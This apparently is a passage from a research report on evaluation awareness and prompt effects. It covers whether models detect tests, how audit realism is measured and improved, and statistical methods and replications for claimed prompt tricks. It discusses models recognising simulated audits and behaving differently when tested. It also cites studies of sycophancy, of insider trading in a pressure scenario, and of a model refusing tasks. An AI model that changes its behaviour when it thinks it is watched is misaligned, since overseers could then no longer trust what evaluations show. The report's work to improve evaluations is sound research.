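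The researchers collected three replies to each of 1,000 MASK questions and had GPT-5.4 score them for awareness of being tested, from 0 (no sign) to 3 (changing behaviour because of it). Between 93.9% and 99.8% of each model's replies scored 0. The probe's scores did not predict which replies would mention a test. Their correlation with GPT-5.4's scores never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value at any layer, and random directions did about as well in most models.

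The link is weak partly because nearly every reply scores 0, which leaves little variation for a probe to predict. Every prompt in this part also came from the same benchmark. Still, the result means that a model not mentioning a test is poor evidence that it hasn't detected one.

When Heidari and colleagues pushed the hidden states of four models towards the "evaluator" end of the direction, the average score for mentions of testing rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points at the strongest settings. So the direction can influence what a model writes, even though its ordinary variation predicts very little.

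In the two models whose earlier training stages were available, the distinction existed before instruction tuning and became clearer afterwards. That fits what Nayan and colleagues found about instruction tuning. Both studies used English, as did the earlier studies that *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews, so the results may not carry over to other languages.

### Measuring how realistic a test is

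Researchers can turn the same ability around and use it to measure a test. Much of this work involves Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario for the model under test and plays both the user and the results of any tools. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied a measure called the realism win rate. A model sees one transcript from an audit and one from real use and ranks them by realism:

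realism win rate = pairs in which the audit ranks as more realistic ÷ all pairs

In audits that checked whether models cheat on coding tasks, the model at first mistook the audit for real use 4.6% of the time. The rate rose to 32.8% when the auditor received system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real use. If the model couldn't tell audits from real use, the rate would be about 50%.

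You can't tell from a low win rate which part of the audit looked wrong. An audit about sabotaging a competitor will look less real than an ordinary chat about recipes, however well the tools work. The AI Security Institute's case study therefore distinguishes between awareness that comes from the task (content, in this report's terms) and awareness that comes from the environment (setting). Its researchers took ordinary coding tasks from their own use of Claude Code, a programming assistant, and had Petri simulate the same kinds of task in an environment closely modelled on Claude Code.

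On these ordinary tasks, the models could barely tell the simulation from real use. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the simulated session 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the scenarios in the same simulated environment were about sabotaging safety research, the models could again recognize the simulation, because of the content.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two ways of making audits more realistic. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next move, a copy of the model under test explains what looks artificial, and the auditor revises. The copy then picks the version that looks more like real use. These are the realism win rates over a broad set of audits:

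| Model under test | Standard audit | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The other method, DISH, runs the model inside the actual software users have, such as Claude Code, and replaces only what comes in from outside. On coding audits, this raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21%, but the other four models stayed at about 3% or less.

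To hold the task fixed, they then took the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and compared the result with the original session. Both transcripts therefore opened with the same message, which was authentic in origin, surface and content. Even so, the best win rate from either method alone stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

This looks much worse than the institute's near-chance result. The models are newer, and comparing directly with the original session may make small oddities easier to spot. If a different model wrote the replies in the original session, some of the gap may also come from the judge reacting to that rather than to the simulation, as Li and colleagues' results suggest.

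An audit can also have a low win rate even if the model suspected nothing while taking it. GPT-5.5 ranked the standard audit as the more realistic transcript in only 1% of pairs, but during the audits it very rarely mentioned being tested, at least in the text researchers could read. Ranking two transcripts side by side is much easier than becoming suspicious of one. A model would see the engineer's message with no tools or files around it and nothing to compare it with.

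## How to tell a special input from ordinary prompt variation

Suppose a model scores eight points higher on 200 similar questions when they are written like the engineer's message about the cracked vessel than when they are written like the test item. With only one version of each, we can't tell whether the gain comes from the message's signs of real use, some other feature of its wording, or chance.

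### The steps of a fair test

A researcher can separate these explanations as follows:

1. Name the supposed trigger in advance, for example a statement that someone will act on the answer today, and name the score that will count as the result.
2. Write many inputs that have this feature but differ in tone, length and vocabulary. Several people should write them, because 30 messages by one person share that person's habits.
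3. Match each input with a control prompt. "We found a 3 mm crack in one of our vessels this morning" might become "In this example, a morning inspection finds a 3 mm crack in a vessel."
4. Use tasks with known answers.
5. Ask each question several times under each prompt.
6. Hide the prompts from whoever marks the answers, and cut any opening line that would give them away, such as sympathy for a worried engineer.
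7. Repeat the comparison on new tasks and other models without changing the feature or the analysis.

Naming the trigger in advance matters because researchers can quickly search through prompts, settings and rules for reading answers, which makes false positives more likely. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives this warning about psychological research with language models.

Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, tested one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on matched prompts in six scenarios, varying the framing while keeping the task and sampling settings fixed. Test-like framing lengthened the model's written reasoning by hundreds of characters or more, but any gains in accuracy were limited or inconsistent. Judging the answers by length alone would therefore have suggested a large effect.

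Known answers matter because a language model used as a judge adds its own variation to the scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 45% of the variance in a judge's scores was noise within questions. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that how the judge was prompted explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, while the choice of judge explained 8.7% and the combination of the two another 5.6%. A researcher who used a single judge could mistake an effect specific to that judge for a general one.

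Results from one pair of models may not hold for another. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a structured marking scheme with a one-sentence instruction lowered a judge's agreement with the correct marks by 4.8 to 6.5 points. Repeated runs varied by at most 0.6 points, so the effect was not sampling noise. But with a different judge and answers from a different model, the size of the effect changed, and on hard queries it reversed.

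### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model's accuracy on a type of question averages 60% across all reasonable wordings of the prompt. Its true accuracy, meaning its score on an unlimited supply of such questions, varies between wordings with an SD of 4 points. Testing each wording on only 200 questions adds chance variation:

SD from questions = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 3.5 points

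Independent sources of variation add as squares, so the score of a single prompt has a larger SD than either source alone:

SD of one score = √(4² + 3.5²) ≈ 5.3 points

The engineer's message scores 68%, which is 8 points, or about 1.5 standard deviations (8 / 5.3), above average. About one in 15 ordinary paraphrases would score at least as high.

The result means even less if the researcher tried several messages and reported the best. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) is on average 1.87 SDs above the mean:

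expected best of 20 = 60 + 1.87 × 5.3 ≈ 69.9%

So the best of 20 ordinary paraphrases would, on average, beat the engineer's message. A user who tries many messages and remembers the one that worked is also picking the best of many, but without counting how many they tried.

The winning paraphrase would probably also do well in a second test. Lasting differences between wordings account for about 57% of the variance in scores (4² / 5.3²), so a prompt that scored 9.9 points above average should score about 5.6 points above average on new questions, even though it was only the best of an ordinary set. Repeating the test can therefore show that the prompt works well, but not that it works well because it looks authentic.

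These figures assume that scores are independent and normally distributed. Real scores may include outliers that would be nearly impossible under a normal distribution, such as the score of a prompt that breaks the answer format. The scores also aren't independent if every prompt uses the same 200 questions, because a hard set lowers them all. The gaps between prompts would then be smaller than an SD of 5.3 implies. But the lasting differences between prompts would remain, and they alone would put the best of 20 prompts about 7.5 points above average (1.87 × 4).

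### More questions or more prompts

Asking more questions reduces only the chance variation. With 2,000 questions per prompt, the SD from chance falls to 1.1 points, but the SD of a score is still 4.1 points, and the best of 20 prompts still scores about 7.7 points above average.

To find out whether authentic-looking inputs do better as a class, the researcher has to compare many of them with many controls. The number of prompts needed in each class is roughly:

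n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference in average score that the researcher wants to detect. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For a difference of 3 points:

| Questions per prompt | SD of one score | Best of 20, above average | Prompts per class | Total answers |
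|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 49 | 19,600 |
| 2,000 | 4.1 | 7.7 | 30 | 120,000 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 7.5 | 28 | Unlimited |

Even with unlimited questions, the researcher needs at least 28 prompts per class. Using 49 prompts with 200 questions each gives the same power as using 30 prompts with 2,000 questions each, and requires about a sixth as many answers.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* shows that collecting more data under a single prompt can make confidence intervals less reliable. It uses language models to judge matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt came reasonably close to this with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78%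 of the time. The extra data narrowed the interval but left it centred on the result for that one judge and prompt.

The same paper estimates how much a developer could gain by entering 27 versions of a model and reporting only the best. With one judge and one prompt, the gain was 56 points on the site's rating scale. Averaging over three judges and five prompts cut it to 32.

The number of prompts needed depends heavily on how much accuracy on the task varies with wording. The paper's four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, so an SD of 4 points would be far too high for that task. If the SD between wordings were 1 point, about five prompts per class would be enough with 2,000 questions each. Researchers can estimate the SD with a small pilot study before deciding how many prompts to write.

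Matching also reduces the number of prompts needed, as long as the researcher compares each input with its own control. If half of the variance between prompts comes from features that both prompts in a pair share, such as length and technical detail, then 15 pairs give about the same precision as 30 unmatched prompts per class.

Comparing answers question by question helps in the same way. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, if the scores of two models that each solve about half the problems are treated as unrelated, they must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also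 averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

In the MMLU experiment in *Hidden Measurement Error*, running every question three times wasted most of the budget because the aim was to estimate a model's overall accuracy, for which the choice of questions matters most. Prediction noise, which repeated runs reduce, becomes more important when two models answer the same questions, because much of the variation between questions cancels. The same should be true of two prompts, though Wang compared models.

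### Why prompts should count as a sample

Psychologists met this problem long before language models. An experimenter might show people 20 nouns and 20 verbs and find that they recognise the nouns faster. If the analysis allows only for differences between people, a significant result shows that new people would probably recognise those 20 nouns faster, but not that they would recognise other nouns faster. Herbert Clark (1973) called the mistake of generalising to other words the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. The analysis treats the words as fixed, as if they were the only ones of interest, when they are a sample from a much larger set.

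Most language materials have to be samples because there are far too many possible words and sentences to test them all (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008). In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments and found that tests allowing for variation between people or between items, but not both, could in extreme cases produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended, raising a 5% risk to 50% or more.

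A claim about authentic-looking inputs covers a whole class of texts, so testing it requires many such texts. Testing one sincere message on 10,000 questions shows only the effect of that message, just as testing one noun on 10,000 people shows only how people respond to that noun. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* extends the point to answers, since a single answer is only one sample of what the prompt could produce.

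*How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers and colleagues, 1999), a reply to Clark summarised by Schuurman (2011), argues that careful matching of items greatly reduces the bias. Matching words on length and frequency is fairly easy, but it is harder to know which properties of a prompt affect a model's output, so a matched pair may still differ in something important.

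A dispute about mathematical reasoning shows how much the analysis can change a result. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) took 100 grade-school problems, made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers, and found that 25 models did worse on the new versions. They took this as a sign that the models lack genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, using an analysis that gives each problem its own baseline difficulty:

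log odds of a right answer = baseline for the problem + effect of being a new version

Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. In five of those, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which made them poor controls. Adjusting for number size removed half of the effects that were still significant.

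The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that the other 12 models did equally well on both sets, because a test based on 100 problems can miss a small drop. But the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have easy numbers, all of the models would do worse on the new versions.

### Ranking one input against its controls

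A researcher who has only one special message can compare it with a set of controls by rank. If the message scores higher than all 19 controls, the p-value is 0.05. When nothing distinguishes the message, each of the 20 prompts is equally likely to come first, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of doing so. More generally:

p = (1 + controls that score at least as high) / (1 + all controls)

This test doesn't assume a normal distribution, but the researcher has to write the controls as carefully as the message. Someone who hopes the sincere message will win may write dull or confusing controls. The test also misses many real effects. In the worked example with 200 questions, a message with a true 8-point advantage would beat all 19 controls only about 39% of the time.

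A rank test can also compare two classes of prompts. If three authentic-looking inputs all score higher than three controls, the p-value is again 0.05, because only one of the 20 ways to choose three prompts out of six picks the top three. With five of each, the same result gives a p-value of 1/252, or about 0.004. Comparing classes uses fewer prompts and gives some evidence about the class.

Testing more features raises the risk of a false positive. A researcher who tests 20 features that have no effect, such as urgency, typos and a job title, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false positive at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. Ranking a single message against controls needs at least 399 controls to reach that threshold. Comparing two classes of prompts can reach it with only six prompts in each, because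 the lowest possible p-value is then 1 in 924, or about 0.001.

The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Długosz and colleagues apply across their models, is less strict than the ordinary Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose four features have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two features pass. The ordinary correction uses 0.0125 for every test, so only the first would pass.

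### Paraphrase checks in practice

Two studies from 2026 check whether an effect persists when the wording changes. Both concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when the facts don't support it, so they measure propensity rather than capability.

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, added cues such as a request for reassurance to otherwise identical prompts. They then replaced three of the cues with two paraphrases each and compared the average effects, in percentage points:

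| Cue | Unsupported statements: original | Unsupported statements: paraphrases | Personal disputes: original | Personal disputes: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for reassurance | +22.4 | +19.8 | +15.3 | +14.2 |
| Expresses distress | −0.8 | +1.4 | +5.2 | +6.1 |
| Asks for an independent judgment | −19.6 | −18.2 | −4.2 | −2.9 |

Five of the six effects kept their direction, and the sixth was close to zero in both wordings. The sizes were also similar, which is more convincing than matching directions alone. But two paraphrases are a very small sample, and averaging them can hide disagreement. The other prompts also had an extra sentence that the neutral prompt lacked. That probably doesn't explain the results, since sentences that questioned the user's view tended to lower sycophancy rather than raise it.

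Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, gave eight models a system prompt of 1,559 words that told them to put accuracy first. It made all of them less sycophantic, but they also more often ignored or misrepresented feelings that users had shared. To find out whether this depended on the wording, the researchers tried two shorter accuracy prompts on four of the models. Sycophancy fell by 22 to 65 points in every model under all three prompts. The side effect was less consistent. These are the percentages of 100 conversations in which a model responded badly to the user's feelings:

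| Model | Ordinary prompt | 1,559 words | 60 words | 164 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 | 39 | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 26 | 27 | 16 |
| Grok 4.6 | 28 | 38 | 50 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 | 10 | 13 | 6 |

When Pulipaka and colleagues ran the same test three times, this measure varied by 4 to 11 points, so the increases for Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol are clearly larger than this variation, but those for DeepSeek are not. Individual conversations varied much more, with only 49% to 62% of the sycophancy scenarios getting the same verdict in all three runs. One striking conversation is therefore very weak evidence of what a prompt does.

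The shorter prompts changed more than the wording. Both dropped the ordinary prompt's friendly persona and asked for short replies, and the 164-word prompt explicitly allowed some warmth. The fall in sycophancy is more convincing because it persisted despite these changes. But when the side effect varies, as it does for Grok, nobody can tell which change caused the variation.

### When the suspected trigger is one exact text

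Paraphrase checks are harder to apply when a single published text seems to be special. Scheurer and colleagues (2024) published a scenario that pressures a model to trade on inside information. In 2026, other researchers reported that some newer models respond very differently to the published prompt than to paraphrases of it. They wrote 200 paraphrases, 50 in each of four length groups, and ran each paraphrase and the original 100 times per model.

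Claude Sonnet 4 always refused to engage in insider trading. Llama 3.3 did so in more than 85% of runs with the original prompt, but in only about 1% with shorter versions. Qwen 3 did so in 0% of runs with much shorter versions and around 30% with slightly shorter ones. The researchers concluded that publishing the prompt had created a blind spot around it, possibly because the text had entered the models' training data.

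The experiment avoids two of the problems in the worked example. The original prompt was the obvious candidate from the start, so nobody picked it for being the most extreme of 201. With 100 runs, the standard deviation due to chance is at most 5 percentage points, which can't explain a gap between 85% and 1%.

The controls are less convincing. A much shorter version may keep the basic meaning but leave out some of the pressure that makes the scenario tempting. The 100 versions of similar length are better controls, but they also had higher violation rates, so length or detail may explain part of the effect. In Llama 2, violations rose with length, and the published prompt's rate was similar to that of other prompts its size. The fairest test is to rank the original by violation rate against the 100 versions closest to it in length. If it ranked first, the p-value would be about 0.01 for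 one model, before any correction for testing several models.

Even if the published prompt ranked first for misbehavior, that would show only that this text is unusual. The claim that publication creates blind spots is about published prompts in general, but the experiment tested only one. A stronger test would use many published prompts, each with unpublished versions of the same length, on models trained before and after publication. Claude Haiku 3, an older model, also misbehaved most around the published prompt. If its training data ended before the scenario appeared, something other than publication must have caused that peak.

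If a model has memorised a text, rewordings of it may fail for the same reason that rewordings of the password failed to unlock Greenblatt and colleagues' models. A failed paraphrase check therefore doesn't show that the original result was luck. To check for luck, the researcher should rerun the exact text and see whether it still scores far outside the range of its controls. But the claim about authentic inputs concerns a feature that many different messages share. If the engineer's exact words worked and other sincere messages did not, the model would be responding to something about those words other than their sincerity.

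## Which claimed prompt effects have been reproduced

Users and researchers have published many phrases that supposedly make language models perform better. Like the engineer's message about the cracked vessel, some tell the model that the answer matters to someone or describe the person asking. If sincerity or urgency brings out extra capability, these phrases should still work when other researchers try them on new questions and models. Some prompt effects have been reproduced in such tests, including Lindsey's finding that telling a model to think about a word changes its hidden states.

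Replicating a finding means testing it in a new experiment with new data, while checking its reproducibility means reanalysing the original data. One group of researchers has done both for emotional phrases in prompts.

### Five techniques retested

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff retested five techniques:

- Emotional appeals add a sentence such as "This is very important to my career."
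- Expert roles tell the model to answer as a specialist in the subject.
- Step-by-step requests add "Let's think step by step."
- User biographies introduce the person asking as either highly or poorly educated.
- Re-reading gives the model the question twice.

The tests were run in June 2024 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They used 150 questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks, 750 in total, chosen by hand because many benchmark questions contained errors or made no sense. To test emotional appeals, each question was given a random phrase from the original study, excluding "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to it instead of doing the task. Answers were scored using software rules, GPT-4o and manual checks.

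These are the average changes in accuracy over all models and benchmarks, compared with the plain question:

| Technique | Change in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | +1 | 0.74 |
| Expert role | +1 | 0.21 |
| Step-by-step request | 0 | 0.80 |
| Highly educated user | −1 | 0.20 |
| Poorly educated user | −1 | 0.27 |

None of these changes is significant. The figures are rounded, and a p-value of 0.74 fits a gain of about 0.3 points better than a gain of 1. Re-reading significantly improved accuracy in both Llama 3 models but in none of the other four.

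The biographies come closest to an authentic-looking input because they give the user a name, a home town and hobbies. They could change a model's writing style without changing whether its answer was correct. In one published example, the user is a barbecue enthusiast from Memphis who left school after third grade. Llama 3-8B answered correctly in dialect, beginning with "Shucks!"

### How much the null results rule out

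Each combination of model and benchmark had only 150 questions. At an accuracy of 80%, the difference between two prompts then has this standard deviation:

SD of the difference = √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 150) ≈ 4.6 points

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 9 points either way. A test this small would miss a true gain of 5 points about four times in five. The largest gain from emotional appeals was 8.7 points, for Llama 3-8B on common-sense questions. It was not statistically significant, but that is very weak evidence that the phrases had no effect there.

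The same caution applies to the one significant step-by-step result, an 11-point drop for Llama 3-70B on one benchmark. With 30 combinations of model and benchmark, chance alone should produce one or two significant results.

Pooling the six models gives 4,500 answers per prompt and shrinks the margin of error to about 1.7 points, so an average gain of more than about 3 points from emotional appeals or expert roles is unlikely. This margin is approximate because all six models answered the same 750 questions. The analysis also treated the two sets of answers as unrelated, and comparing them question by question would probably have detected smaller effects.

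Drawing the emotional phrases at random was a good choice because it tests emotional appeals as a class. But each phrase then appeared with only about 75 questions per model, so the study can't rule out that a particular phrase works well.

Two of the replications also measured something different from the original studies. In the original study of expert roles, GPT-4's answers were compared on overall quality, and those written in an expert role were preferred 48.5% of the time, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues measured accuracy. Perez and colleagues (2022) reported that models answer less accurately when the user seems poorly educated, but they used a benchmark of common misconceptions. A model might repeat a misconception to a user who seems likely to believe it and still solve a reasoning problem for the same user. That would be a propensity, which the replication's questions were not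 designed to detect.

### Where EmotionPrompt's 115% came from

The best-known claim about emotional appeals comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They wrote 11 phrases to add to prompts, based on ideas from psychology such as self-monitoring and confidence in one's abilities. They reported that their method, EmotionPrompt, gave a relative improvement of 115% on 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of difficult tests.

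On the scale they used, 0 is random guessing and 100 is the level of a human expert. These are the average scores of their six models:

| Original prompt | No phrase | Average of 11 phrases | Best phrase for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| Written by a program | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The best phrases raised the score by 17% with human-written prompts and by 213% with machine-written ones, an average of 115%.

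This figure is so large for two reasons. First, selecting the best of 11 phrases for each task raises the result even if the phrases' scores differ only by chance, as with the best of 20 paraphrases in the previous section's example. Second, the machine-written prompts initially scored so close to zero that a gain of 5 points on a 100-point scale more than tripled their score.

Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated the improvement using the average of all the phrases. They arrived at 4.42% for BIG-Bench and 2.58% over all the benchmarks. The second figure matches what you get by adding up the average scores for human-written prompts on BIG-Bench and on a set of easier tasks, which the models did both with and without worked examples:

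(51.98 + 50.02 + 10.61) / (51.65 + 47.97 + 10.16) − 1 ≈ 2.58%

That is an average gain of slightly less than one point. It leaves out the machine-written prompts, where the phrases helped most. Including them raises the figure to about 3.6%, so leaving them out explains little of the difference from 115%.

The gain with the machine-written prompts doesn't depend on picking the best phrase. On average, the emotional phrases raised GPT-4's BIG-Bench score with these prompts from 6.70 to 14.67. But GPT-4 scored 22.69 with the human-written prompts and no emotional phrase. The phrases seem to have partly made up for bad prompts, and a neutral extra sentence might have done the same.

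With good prompts, the effect was sometimes negative. On the easier tasks without worked examples, the phrases on average raised scores for three models and lowered them for the other three, including GPT-4.

Li, Wang and colleagues also had 106 people rate GPT-4's answers to open-ended tasks, and the ratings were 10.9% higher when the prompts included emotional phrases. The replication didn't cover this result. The increase could be real, but people can rate an essay or poem higher because the model wrote it differently, without any change in what the model can do.

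### Later tests of emotional phrases

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*, extended their tests to Vicuna and BLOOM, two of the model families in the original EmotionPrompt study. They again found almost no significant differences for any technique. This makes it less plausible that EmotionPrompt worked on the models of 2023 and that later models no longer need it.

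*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) also points to small effects. It tested joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity in messages written by people and by a model, and accuracy changed by between −0.1% and +2.2%. The paper's text puts every change below 2%, but its table shows the 2.2% increase for encouraging messages written by people, where accuracy rose from 91% to 93%.

The study is weak evidence by itself. It tested only GPT-4o mini, which also wrote most of the emotional messages, and it has no significance tests. Accuracy was already around 90%, which left little room for improvement. But the study's results agree with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose emotional openings barely changed accuracy on mathematics problems.

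The emotional messages had a larger effect on tone. GPT-4o mini compared its replies with and without the added message and chose the more positive one. On mathematics tasks, it chose the reply to the encouraging version 73% of the time when a model had written the encouragement, and the reply to the insecure version 27% of the time. An emotional message can therefore change how a model responds to someone's work while hardly affecting how often it gets facts right.

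### Expert roles and step-by-step requests

Other tests of expert roles mostly agree with the replication. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a review for life scientists, lists one study in which expert roles made no significant difference on 2,410 questions from MMLU. But it also lists a study by Kong and colleagues in which role-play raised accuracy on algebra problems from 53.5% to 63.8%. A role could help with algebra by leading the model to write out its working, as a teacher would.

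The earlier evidence for step-by-step requests is stronger. Kojima and colleagues (2022) reported an average improvement of about 36% across 17 models, using the same sentence that had no overall effect in 2024. A gain that large is unlikely to have been luck. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that developers have since trained models to reason step by step without being asked. If so, models now reason this way with or without the extra sentence, and comparing the two prompts no longer tests the original claim.

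The length of GPT-4o's replies suggests that it already reasoned without being asked. Its replies to the plain questions averaged 531 characters, although the correct answers were only a few words or a number. Asking it to reason step by step raised the average to 931 characters but left accuracy almost unchanged. However, the request didn't significantly help GPT-3.5 either, even though that model often didn't reason unasked. The choice of questions may also matter, since the largest average gain, 2.8 points, was on the arithmetic benchmark.

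Jerge and Evans (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, found a similar pattern for a wider group of methods. Methods that substantially improved weaker models often did not improve stronger ones.

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, looked for this change directly. They partially replicated a study by Khojah and colleagues (2025) of prompts for writing code, using an older and a newer model from each of three families. These are the average numbers of tasks solved, out of 195:

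| Model | Plain request | Step-by-step request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 81.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.7 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-Large | 79.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 71.7 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the effects of prompting techniques change differently across model families as newer models are released. Only the Mistral results fit the idea that step-by-step requests once helped and no longer do, because the older GPT and Qwen models did not benefit from them. Mistral-Large is both newer and many times bigger than Mistral-7B, so either its age or its size could explain the difference. All the changes are small for a test of 195 tasks.

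Comparing a new score with an old published one is risky, even for the same model and tasks. With the plain request, GPT-4o solved 47.7% of these tasks in the original study and 42.3% in the new one. That difference is larger than any effect of the step-by-step request in the table. Developers can update a model without changing its name, and small differences in how researchers extract and run the code could also affect the score.

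In the original study, Khojah and colleagues found that giving the model worked examples or the function's signature (its name and expected inputs) had the clearest effect on correctness. Giving the model an expert role had no significant effect. The prompts that helped most reliably supplied information about the task.

### Giving the model the question twice

Re-reading has the best replication record of the five techniques, although it first appeared to replicate only in part. Xu and colleagues originally reported average gains of 2.5 to 2.9 points. With 750 questions per model, the replication had a margin of error of about 4 points, so in the GPT models it could easily have missed a true gain of the size Xu and colleagues reported. The results for Llama 3 were much too strong to be chance. If accuracy was near 75%, the test statistics imply gains of about 8 points for the smaller model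 and 10 for the larger.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) later found the effect in many more models by repeating the whole prompt. They tested seven models from four developers on ten sets of questions and told the models not to reason first. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of the 70 comparisons and significantly lowered it in none. Their threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four significant improvements and about as many significant declines.

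Fourteen of the comparisons used two tasks that the researchers designed to show the effect. Repetition also helped in at least 33 of the other 56, a minimum that assumes it helped in all 14.

Repeating a prompt may help because a language model processes text in order, so its representation of each word can draw only on earlier words. When the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without any information from the question. In a second copy, every word comes after a complete version of the prompt. Consistent with this explanation, repetition helped more when the options came first. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so length alone can't explain the gain.

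In one task, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to find the 25th name in a list of 50. It succeeded 21% of the time when given the prompt once and 97% when given it twice. The second copy added no information, so the model already had this capability by Greenblatt and colleagues' definition. This is one of the clearest examples of a prompt unlocking a skill in an ordinary model, and repeating the prompt did not make it look more authentic.

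When Leviathan and colleagues let the models reason before answering, repeating the prompt made a significant difference in only 6 of 28 comparisons, five of them improvements. They note that models often begin their reasoning by restating the request, which would make a second copy redundant.

### Politeness, threats and tips

Yin and colleagues (2024) found that moderate politeness improved performance on some language tasks. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested politeness with unusually many repetitions in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times each, beginning each prompt with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question."

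When a question counted as passed if more than half the answers were right, GPT-4o mini's pass rate was 6.6 percentage points higher with the polite opening. GPT-4o's was 4 points higher with the order, though that difference wasn't significant. Neither model showed a significant difference when passing required 90 or 100 correct answers out of 100.

Accuracy on individual questions varied far more. On one question, GPT-4o's accuracy under the two openings differed by 61 points, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. These differences are too large to be noise over 100 runs. But each tone had only one wording, and ordinary rewording also changes many individual answers, so we have no reason to attribute the differences to tone.

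The evidence on threats is less developed. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that threats sometimes improved performance, but notes that the cause might be the complexity of the prompts or some other factor. Only matched control prompts could separate these explanations.

The tipping claim began with a social media post suggesting that models respond better when the user offers them a tip. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested this by adding either a refusal to tip or an offer of $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a perfect response. The wording stays nearly the same as the amount rises, so if models respond to the incentive, larger sums should have a larger effect. The paper tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are too old to establish how current models behave.

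### Did ChatGPT work less hard in winter?

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT was giving shorter answers and refusing tasks. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that some wondered if ChatGPT had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. This claim is about the date in the prompt, one of the details that can make an input look like real use.

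Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt according to CIO Dive, gave GPT-4 Turbo a coding task with a system message that set the date in either May or December. According to BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, he collected 477 responses for each month. They averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%, with a p-value below one in a million.

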